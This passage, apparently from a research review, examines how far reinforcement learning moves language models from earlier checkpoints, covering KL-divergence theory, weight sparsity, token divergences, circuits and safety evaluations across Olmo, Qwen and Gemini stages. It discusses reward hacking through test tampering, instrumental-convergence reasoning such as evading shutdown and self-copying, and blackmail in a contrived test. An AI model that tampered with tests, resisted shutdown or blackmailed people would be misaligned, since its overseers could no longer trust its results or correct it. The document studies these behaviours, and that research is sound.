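The last term does not depend on q, so the closest such distribution is π(·|S), the model's own output with the failures filtered out. A policy-gradient update (the kind that GRPO and PPO make) moves the model a little towards this filtered distribution. The next update does the same from wherever the model now stands. Under the theorem's assumptions, the process ends at

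$$\pi^{\dagger}=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^{*}\cap\,\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where P* is the set of policies that always earn the reward and Π is the set that the model can represent. Of all the perfect policies available to it, reinforcement learning finds the one nearest its starting point.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The reward must be pass or fail, the set of possible responses must be finite, and the representable policies must form an exponential family. Each step towards the filtered distribution must be exact, or have errors small enough that their sum stays finite. Two further conditions seem to conflict, because every representable policy must give every response some probability, yet at least one policy must always be correct. The result can therefore hold only as a limit that training approaches, unless every response is correct. Shenfeld and colleagues concede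 that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, and present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

Even where the theorem holds, the nearest perfect policy can be far from the starting model. It is at least as far as a policy that keeps only the starting model's correct samples, which is 6.9 nats away if the starting model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The nearest policy may also behave badly. Suppose the starting model solves a hard programming task honestly in 1% of attempts and tampers with the tests in another 1%, and both earn the reward. The nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps the two in the same proportion, so it tampers with the tests in half of its attempts.

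In a pipeline with several stages, the theorem's π₀ is the output of the previous stage.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and counted the weights that had not changed. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They count preference methods such as DPO, which learn from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, as reinforcement learning and include them in the sample.

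They also compared R1-Zero with V3-Base and found that 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Such comparisons between a very large model and its pretrained checkpoint, with no SFT in between, are rare. They say the run lasted more than 8,000 steps, while DeepSeek reports 10,400.

Several of their experiments suggest the same cause as Shenfeld and colleagues' work. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own filtered answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left 7% to 8% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%). The changes also accumulated. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints, but by the end 23% differed from their starting values.

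Rounding causes some of this sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with between two and three significant digits, so an update smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight can disappear when the weight is stored. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated a run in float32, a more precise format, the model performed identically but the update was no longer sparse.

Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less, so a weight of 0.001 could change by up to 1% and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another. They do not report R1-Zero's share at the stricter tolerance.

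Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted changed weights using a test that scales with the size of each weight. They still found that SFT changed far more weights than reinforcement learning did, though reinforcement learning changed more than the earlier counts suggested. The table gives the percentage of weights that changed in each stage.

| Pretrained checkpoint | Changed by SFT | Changed by reinforcement learning |
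|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then R1 distillation, then ProRL | 97.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, then Klear-Reasoner's SFT and GRPO | 99.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT and GRPO applied separately | 81.2 | 31.7 |

The first row shows the ancestry of NVIDIA's ProRL model. ProRL's long training, over 3,000 steps according to Zhu and colleagues, seems to have changed somewhat more of the weights than three other GRPO runs from the same distilled checkpoint, which changed 46% to 55%.

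### Where the updates fall

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding alone explains the pattern, because the changed weights are not scattered at random. They compared five runs that started from the R1 distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

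To describe the locations of the changed weights, they split each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies its input along them. The strongest are the principal directions, and the principal weights are the entries that contribute most to them. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small-magnitude weights more often. It also barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them considerably. Models trained as agents, for example for web research or software engineering, showed the same pattern.

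Zhu and colleagues offer a three-part explanation. Each on-policy update can change the model's output only a little. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers the update away from the principal directions, where a small change would have a large effect. Finally, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparser than it is. To test the role of structure, they scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others.

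This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning works within the structure that earlier training built. It supports the small-update argument if the starting model is a pretrained checkpoint. But most of the models in the study had already been through SFT, which had rotated the principal directions, so the structure that reinforcement learning preserved in them came partly from SFT.

### Few changed weights, large changes in behavior

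The share of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold even though 86% of its weights stayed the same. The 14% that changed is about 94 billion of its 671 billion weights, more than Llama-3.3-70B has in total.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were sparse but had almost full rank, meaning that the changes to a weight matrix could affect nearly every direction in which it acts. When they trained only the weights that had changed in an earlier run, they got nearly the same model, with a slightly higher score on mathematics (72.2% against 69.8%). Zhu and colleagues froze a model's large principal weights and found that training the remaining 70% or so of the parameters reproduced both the accuracy of ordinary training and its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

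Zhu and colleagues cite Schulman's 2025 report that a rank-one LoRA adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, can match reinforcement learning on all the weights. In the cue experiments on Olmo-3-7B, editing one matrix produced nearly the same mathematics gains as supplying the cue.

In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues saw forgetting after some small changes to the weights and no forgetting after some large ones. An auditor with only the weights could count how many had changed, but could not infer from that count whether the model now cheats.

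### A few decisive tokens

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their main starting point, the pretrained checkpoint Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. For each pair, they gave both models the same text, written by the trained one, and compared the models' probabilities for the next token at every position.

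The measure of difference was Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Unlike KL, it is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The differences were concentrated at the beginning of a response and, to a lesser extent, at the end. A version of the same model trained by SFT differed from the original at many more positions.

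Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few large differences mattered. They let one model write the response but drew the next token from the other wherever the two models diverged by more than a threshold. The table gives results on AIME 2024 and the number of tokens that actually changed.

| Model writing the response | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
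|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-32B | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

Swapping in about 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the original model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. Many of the swapped tokens would have looked interchangeable to a reader.

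The trained models' top-ranked tokens were mostly ones that already had a high probability in the original model. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the original's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the original, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

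Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes targeted refinements and does not shift the whole policy. Their conclusion fairly describes the token probabilities, and it supports the idea that the trained model uses options already available to the pretrained model. But the swap experiments do not show that the original model could nearly have matched the trained model by itself, because the trained model determined both where the swaps occurred and what was inserted.

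The results also explain how a disposition can change a great deal while the average divergence per token stays tiny. If a coding agent decides at one token in 10,000 whether to tamper with the tests, its tampering rate could go from 1% to 50% while the token probabilities at the other 9,999 positions stayed the same.

During a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the largest token divergences grew faster than the rest. Longer training may therefore keep changing the model's important choices while leaving its predictions for the typical token nearly unchanged.

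### Circuits before and after each stage

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the circuit for chemistry questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in two versions of it, one trained by SFT and one by reinforcement learning. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behavior. The components they studied were attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to draw information from. They replaced the activity of particular heads with activity from an altered question to find which heads had to be replaced to change the answer.

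The original circuit contained 297 attention heads, about half of the model's total. The SFT model's circuit kept about 52% of them, and the reinforcement learning model's kept about 68%. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, SFT kept 63.5% after one epoch and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% and 72.5%.

The paper seems inconsistent about whether reinforcement learning followed SFT. The methods section describes applying SFT to the original model and then reinforcement learning to the result. In that case, SFT removed nearly half of the original circuit and reinforcement learning restored part of it, so the figures could separate the contributions of the two stages. But in the results, both kinds of training begin with the original circuit fully intact, as they would if each had started from the original model. If so, the study compares SFT and reinforcement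 learning as alternatives and does not show what reinforcement learning does after SFT.

The overlaps are also less impressive when compared with chance. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, or 46% of the total, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original heads on average. The observed 52% is barely higher. For reinforcement learning, the observed overlap is 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how well two searches on the same model agree, so some of the apparent loss could be noise in the search.

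Rojas Nunez and colleagues' result also fits poorly with Shenfeld and colleagues' account. The model trained by reinforcement learning retained more of its old skills and more of the circuit than the SFT model did, even though its output had diverged further in KL. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues define theirs on the tests of old skills. This difference makes the conflict less direct but no less puzzling, because one would expect divergence on the old tasks to track forgetting at least as well as divergence on the new one. The result comes from one small model and one task, so it is only a reason for caution about using KL to measure what a model has kept.

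### What a baseline after SFT leaves out

The table lists the main runs and the checkpoint each study compared against. A dash means the main text does not give the length of the run.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Already post-trained? | Parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | 3 billion | One epoch |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, R1-Zero | V3-Base | No | 671 billion | Over 8,000 steps |
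| Mukherjee and colleagues, Eurus-2 | Eurus-2-7B-SFT | Yes | 7 billion | Fewer than 400 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues, ProRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 1.5 billion | Over 3,000 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues, Klear-Reasoner | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Yes | 8 billion | — |
| Zhu and colleagues, 14B comparison | Qwen3-14B-Base | No | 14 billion | — |
| Meng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | No | 32 billion | — |
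| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Yes | 3 billion | Two epochs |

When the starting checkpoint was already post-trained, the result describes only one stage of a pipeline. The same studies found that SFT, which usually comes before RL, moves a model further, so drift measured from the SFT checkpoint probably leaves out the larger movement. For example, training on R1's text changed 97% of the weights in ProRL's ancestor before NVIDIA began its own training.

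In the mathematics experiment in RL's Razor, the SFT models learned from correct solutions that Shenfeld and colleagues had sampled from DeepSeek-R1. The large effect they measured for SFT was therefore the effect of imitating a model that reinforcement learning had already changed, much like DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into the smaller Qwen models. By Byrnes's rule, this SFT would count as reinforcement learning. The comparison is good evidence that on-policy training moves a model less than imitating another model does, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning has little influence on a model also trained by imitation.

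However, SFT may not move a model far if the examples closely resemble what the model would already have generated. Qwen3's third stage used the model's own filtered answers as its reasoning examples, so that part of the training may have moved it only slightly. The R1 distilled models are at the other extreme, since their examples came from another developer's model. Dev3 is harder to place because Dev2 generated most of its examples and shared its pretrained ancestor, but had already been through reinforcement learning.

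Mukherjee and colleagues' method could help show how much of R1's change from V3-Base came before its final reinforcement learning run. R1-Zero differs from V3-Base in 14% of its weights by the original count. If R1 differs in 90%, as the figures for other SFT stages suggest, most of that change must have come before the final run, unless that run altered far more weights than R1-Zero's much longer one did. Finding out what the extra changes do would require comparing the two models' outputs.

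## Experiments that follow values and safety behaviour through the stages

Most of the measurements so far compare models on mathematics or science problems, while the small-update argument is about how a model tends to behave. There is a theorem to roughly the effect that two checkpoints close in KL divergence also refuse, deceive and cheat about equally often, but it guarantees very little for models that write long responses. The better evidence comes from researchers who gave the same tests of values or safety to several checkpoints of one model.

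### What a small divergence guarantees

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a limit on how much fine-tuning can change a model's average score on a test. Let f give each response a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for cheating and 0 for an honest attempt. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}f(y)-\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}f(y)\Big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big],$$

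where x ranges over the test's prompts. The proof limits the change in score to twice the total variation between the models, then applies Pinsker's inequality.

If the divergence is 0.5 nats on every prompt, the right side equals 1. A score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative at 0.5 nats or more. Even an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 5,000-token response, which gives a bound of 3.2.

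The change in such a score is at most the total variation, so the bound tightens from √(2·KL) to √(KL/2). Even the tighter bound rules nothing out from 2 nats upward. No better proof could give a useful general limit at 5 nats, because by the −ln p rule for filtered samples, that divergence is enough to take a behavior from 0.7% of responses to all of them. The tighter bound guarantees that no behavior changes by more than 10 percentage points only if the divergence is below 0.02 nats per response, or 0.000004 nats per token over 5,000 tokens.

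The bound also covers only the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. Suppose one test prompt in a hundred gives the model a chance to cheat, and training raises cheating on those prompts from 1% to 50% but changes nothing else. The average divergence is only 0.016 nats. The bound correctly limits the change in the average score to about one percentage point, even though the model now cheats on half the prompts that allow it. If the test set has no such prompts, the measured divergence is zero.

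KL divergence can predict changes in practice, though it cannot guarantee them. Khan and colleagues found that models with a larger KL divergence from their starting point on the new task lost more performance on other tests. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially scored 80.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 35.7 on SafetyBench. After SFT on another model's solutions, it scored 42.7 and 31.1, and after GRPO it scored 80.2 and 35.4. These results agree with those of Shenfeld and colleagues and share their limitation, since the starting model was already an assistant. SFT on answers sampled from the starting model also lowered its ARC-Challenge score, to 51.8, so training a model on its own answers does not always preserve its abilities.

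### Divergence and behavior in four kinds of training

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* measures divergence on prompts that test trustworthiness, as the theorem requires. It compares four pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters. The first pair is an ordinary Qwen assistant and its pretrained checkpoint. The other three use that assistant as the baseline for a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces (s1.1), a model trained with GRPO (DeepScaleR) and the smallest R1 distilled model. The table gives the KL divergences.

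| Model | Baseline | Questions about recent news | Ethics questions | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| s1.1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |

All these values are far above 2 nats, so the bound does not rule out any change in behavior. The paper also tested behavior directly, averaging over models of several sizes in each group. These percentages are for ordinary prompts, with no attempt to provoke the model.

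| Measure | Assistants | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Accuracy on ethics questions | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The paper concludes that larger divergences often go with larger losses of trustworthiness. The SFT models, which diverged most, fit this pattern on toxicity and ethics but were no more prone to stereotypes than the assistants. On toxic prompts, the distilled model diverged slightly more than DeepScaleR, yet the distilled models as a group were much less toxic than the GRPO group. The two tables can be compared only loosely, because the divergences come from single small models and the behavior results from groups of models. Still, divergence measures how much the output changed and doesn't show which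 behaviors changed.

The baselines are a bigger problem, because neither row compares a model with the one its training started from. The paper describes its assistants as matched to the reasoning models, but DeepSeek made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and DeepScaleR's developers started from the distilled model. DeepScaleR is closer to the assistant than the distilled model is in every column, so its large divergence on toxic prompts probably predates its reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect of GRPO would require comparing DeepScaleR with the distilled model, which the KL tables don't do.

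The GRPO group is also mixed, because it includes Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller Qwen3 models that Alibaba trained by distillation. The group averages are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning by itself.

To explain why reasoning models diverge so far, the paper splits the divergence into one part for the reasoning trace and another for the answer given that trace, much as the earlier formula separated strategy from wording. Traces are usually much longer than answers, so small differences per token can make the first part large even when the second is close to zero. Behaviour can still get worse when the second part is small, because if a trace ends in a plan to alter the tests, a model that turns plans into answers exactly as before will carry it out.

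### Which stage sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed from the pretrained checkpoint onward. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 11 subjects, using 550 questions such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times at many points in training, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the subject.

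SFT changed these opinions quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same checkpoint on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The data explains the difference fairly well, because 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach instruction following, not opinions about immigration.

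Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give guarded, neutral answers. The largest effect of SFT in this study may therefore come partly from OpenAI's RLHF.

Preference training came next, with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO that uses no reference model). Bhatia and colleagues say that it caused "minimal to no value drift" on standard data, but some of their figures show larger shifts. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO lowered neutrality by 0.17, nearly half of what SFT had added in the example above.

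The preferred and rejected answers in standard sets mostly differ in style, so they give little training signal for changing a model's opinions. To test this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When training favored the supportive answers, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, more than SFT had moved any opinion described above. PPO barely changed it. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more movement. But the penalty's reference was the SFT checkpoint, so PPO was preserving the opinions SFT had just installed, whatever the pretrained model's had been.

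None of these runs used rewards from a program that checks answers, but a comparison by Google DeepMind probably does include such training. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that the company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

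In one test, the models faced moral dilemmas, and a grader recorded wrong decisions and signs that a model had detected that it was being tested. Other tests measured unsafe answers, needless refusals and behavior on 50,000 real user prompts. In a coding environment, the models had to speed up a program timed by a script they could not edit, and a grader looked for cheating. The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" in all of these tests. The team had not expected this, and it warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

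This evidence is the best support so far for the second premise at frontier scale, because it concerns dispositions and includes a real opportunity to cheat. It supports a version of the premise that starts from the SFT checkpoint. If pretraining and SFT together produce Gemini's safety properties, a small later change leaves the model close to what it learned from the SFT data.

Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, suggests that some of that data came from models. It discusses removing "rollouts" (responses generated by a model) that show an unwanted trait, which often works surprisingly badly. The SFT-only Gemini had three traits that the team calls hereditary and did not find in other models: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If reinforcement-trained Gemini models wrote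 those rollouts, the two versions of Gemini might behave alike because the SFT-only version had already absorbed the effects of reinforcement learning through text. This is a serious possibility, since a disposition passed through correct and filtered answers in Tang and Yen's experiments.

### Safety at the public Olmo 3 checkpoints

Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so anyone can test them, whereas only Google can repeat the Gemini comparison. Olmo 3's post-training has two main branches, which produced an ordinary assistant called Instruct and a reasoning model called Think. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A third branch, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

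In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints the harmful requests from two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a Claude model judged to give real help with the request.

| Branch | Benchmark | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
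| Instruct | AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Think | SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Think | AILuminate | 35.4 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

Whether Instruct became safer depends on the baseline. Its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate was 26 points lower than Base's but twice that of the SFT checkpoint. A developer could therefore cite the drop from Base as evidence that reinforcement learning made the model safer, without mentioning that the drop came from SFT.

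The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained checkpoint, without SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, compared with 39.0% for Base, the starting checkpoint. The rate was 35.1% for the mathematics model, 25.7% for the coding model, 20.2% for a model trained on a mixture and 10.3% for the instruction-following model. The change from Base therefore ranged from a 17-point increase to a 29-point decrease, depending on the training tasks.

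The models may have moved very little to produce these large changes in behavior. The smallest divergence consistent with the drop to 10.3% is 0.21 nats per response, and for the rise to 55.7% it is 0.06. Wang and colleagues found that the same base model is sensitive to opening tokens, which may explain the changes, since an RL-Zero run could change the unsafe rate a great deal just by changing how responses begin. If so, the base model's disposition was never very firm, and staying close to it offers little protection.

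A model's safety behaviour can change without any training. Latif and colleagues also tested four small Qwen3 models with thinking switched off and on, using the same weights. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion one, though the second difference could be chance. Many of the differences between Olmo's stages are about this size, so a comparison between checkpoints has to use the same mode as well as the same prompts.

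### Changes that accumulate and changes that reverse

Researchers need to run the same test at three or more checkpoints to tell whether a behaviour changed steadily or rose and then fell. The clearest example so far covers sixteen checkpoints.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Think for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources or protection from shutdown. Their benchmark has 76 tasks covering themes such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and hiding unwanted behavior. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumentally convergent reasoning.

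| Checkpoint | Responses with such reasoning (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0 | 16–36 |
| After DPO | 38.2 | 28–49 |
| RL step 200 | 46.1 | 34–58 |
| RL step 800 | 22.4 | 13–32 |
| Final | 11.8 | 5–20 |

A before-and-after comparison would show a fall of 13 points but miss a rise of 21 points in between. The peak at step 200 is uncertain because the rate moved between 34% and 41% at the neighboring checkpoints and each task accounts for 1.3 points. The later decline is more convincing because it continues over several checkpoints. Between SFT and the final model, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3, which gives p ≈ 0.02 on a simple sign test. Between SFT and DPO, it started on 18 tasks and stopped on 8, which gives p ≈ 0.08 on the same test.

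If the decline is real, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reversed a change made by preference training and took the behaviour below its SFT level, although the rewards did not target it. This would mean that later stages don't always add to the effects of earlier ones. But a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write far more than that, so some of the later decline could come from longer responses that were cut off before the model reached a decision.

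Latif and colleagues' results on the same model family contain a weaker reversal. DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both main branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, where Instruct ended slightly above its SFT rate and Think slightly below. On AILuminate, both branches finished above their SFT rates, so the net effect of the later stages depends on the benchmark.

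Other traits persist through every stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 distinguishes sound sources from flawed ones after SFT, after DPO and after two successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Its sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of methods went from 0.44 to 0.39, then to 0.53 and 0.61, so the improvements from the two rounds of reinforcement learning accumulated. Its sensitivity to made-up statistics was already low before reinforcement learning, at 0.02 after SFT, and was still only 0.06 at the end.

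*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Tülu 3. The SFT data gave the model narrow, unintended habits, and later stages strengthened some of them and weakened others. The habits generally did not disappear, and the researchers could not find a simple rule to predict which would strengthen and which would weaken. An auditor therefore cannot assume that later training will correct a bad habit from SFT, or that it will amplify it.

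Repairing safety behaviour deliberately may be easier. Latif and colleagues fine-tuned VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests, using only 30 different training prompts. They added random noise to the weights, kept the directions that scored well, and pulled the weights back toward their starting values to protect the model's reasoning. Unsafe output fell, while mathematics scores largely held up. The starting values were the reasoning model's own, so staying close to them preserved its skills but did not bring it closer to a pretrained checkpoint.

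A study of image models shows how a late baseline limits what an experiment can show about how changes accumulate. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the object that would meet a person's need, such as a bucket for soapy water, and draw a box around it. The reward depended on the box and the response's format. Sometimes the model drew the right box but named the wrong object. They call this "thinking drift", which is a narrower use of "drift" than a change from an earlier checkpoint.

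Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, this mismatch rose from 4.01% to 4.98% of 10,000 test samples. More samples changed than the net increase suggests, since 229 showed the mismatch only after training and 132 only before it. Among the 539 boxes that training newly corrected, 15.8% came with the wrong object, compared with 6.5% of the correct boxes before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the result seems to have produced some correct answers based on faulty reasoning.

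The 4.01% is the mismatch rate after a cold start on reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model, and the study does not report the rate before the cold start. The cold start might have raised the rate to 4.01%, in which case both stages increased it. It might equally have lowered the rate, in which case reinforcement learning reversed part of that reduction.
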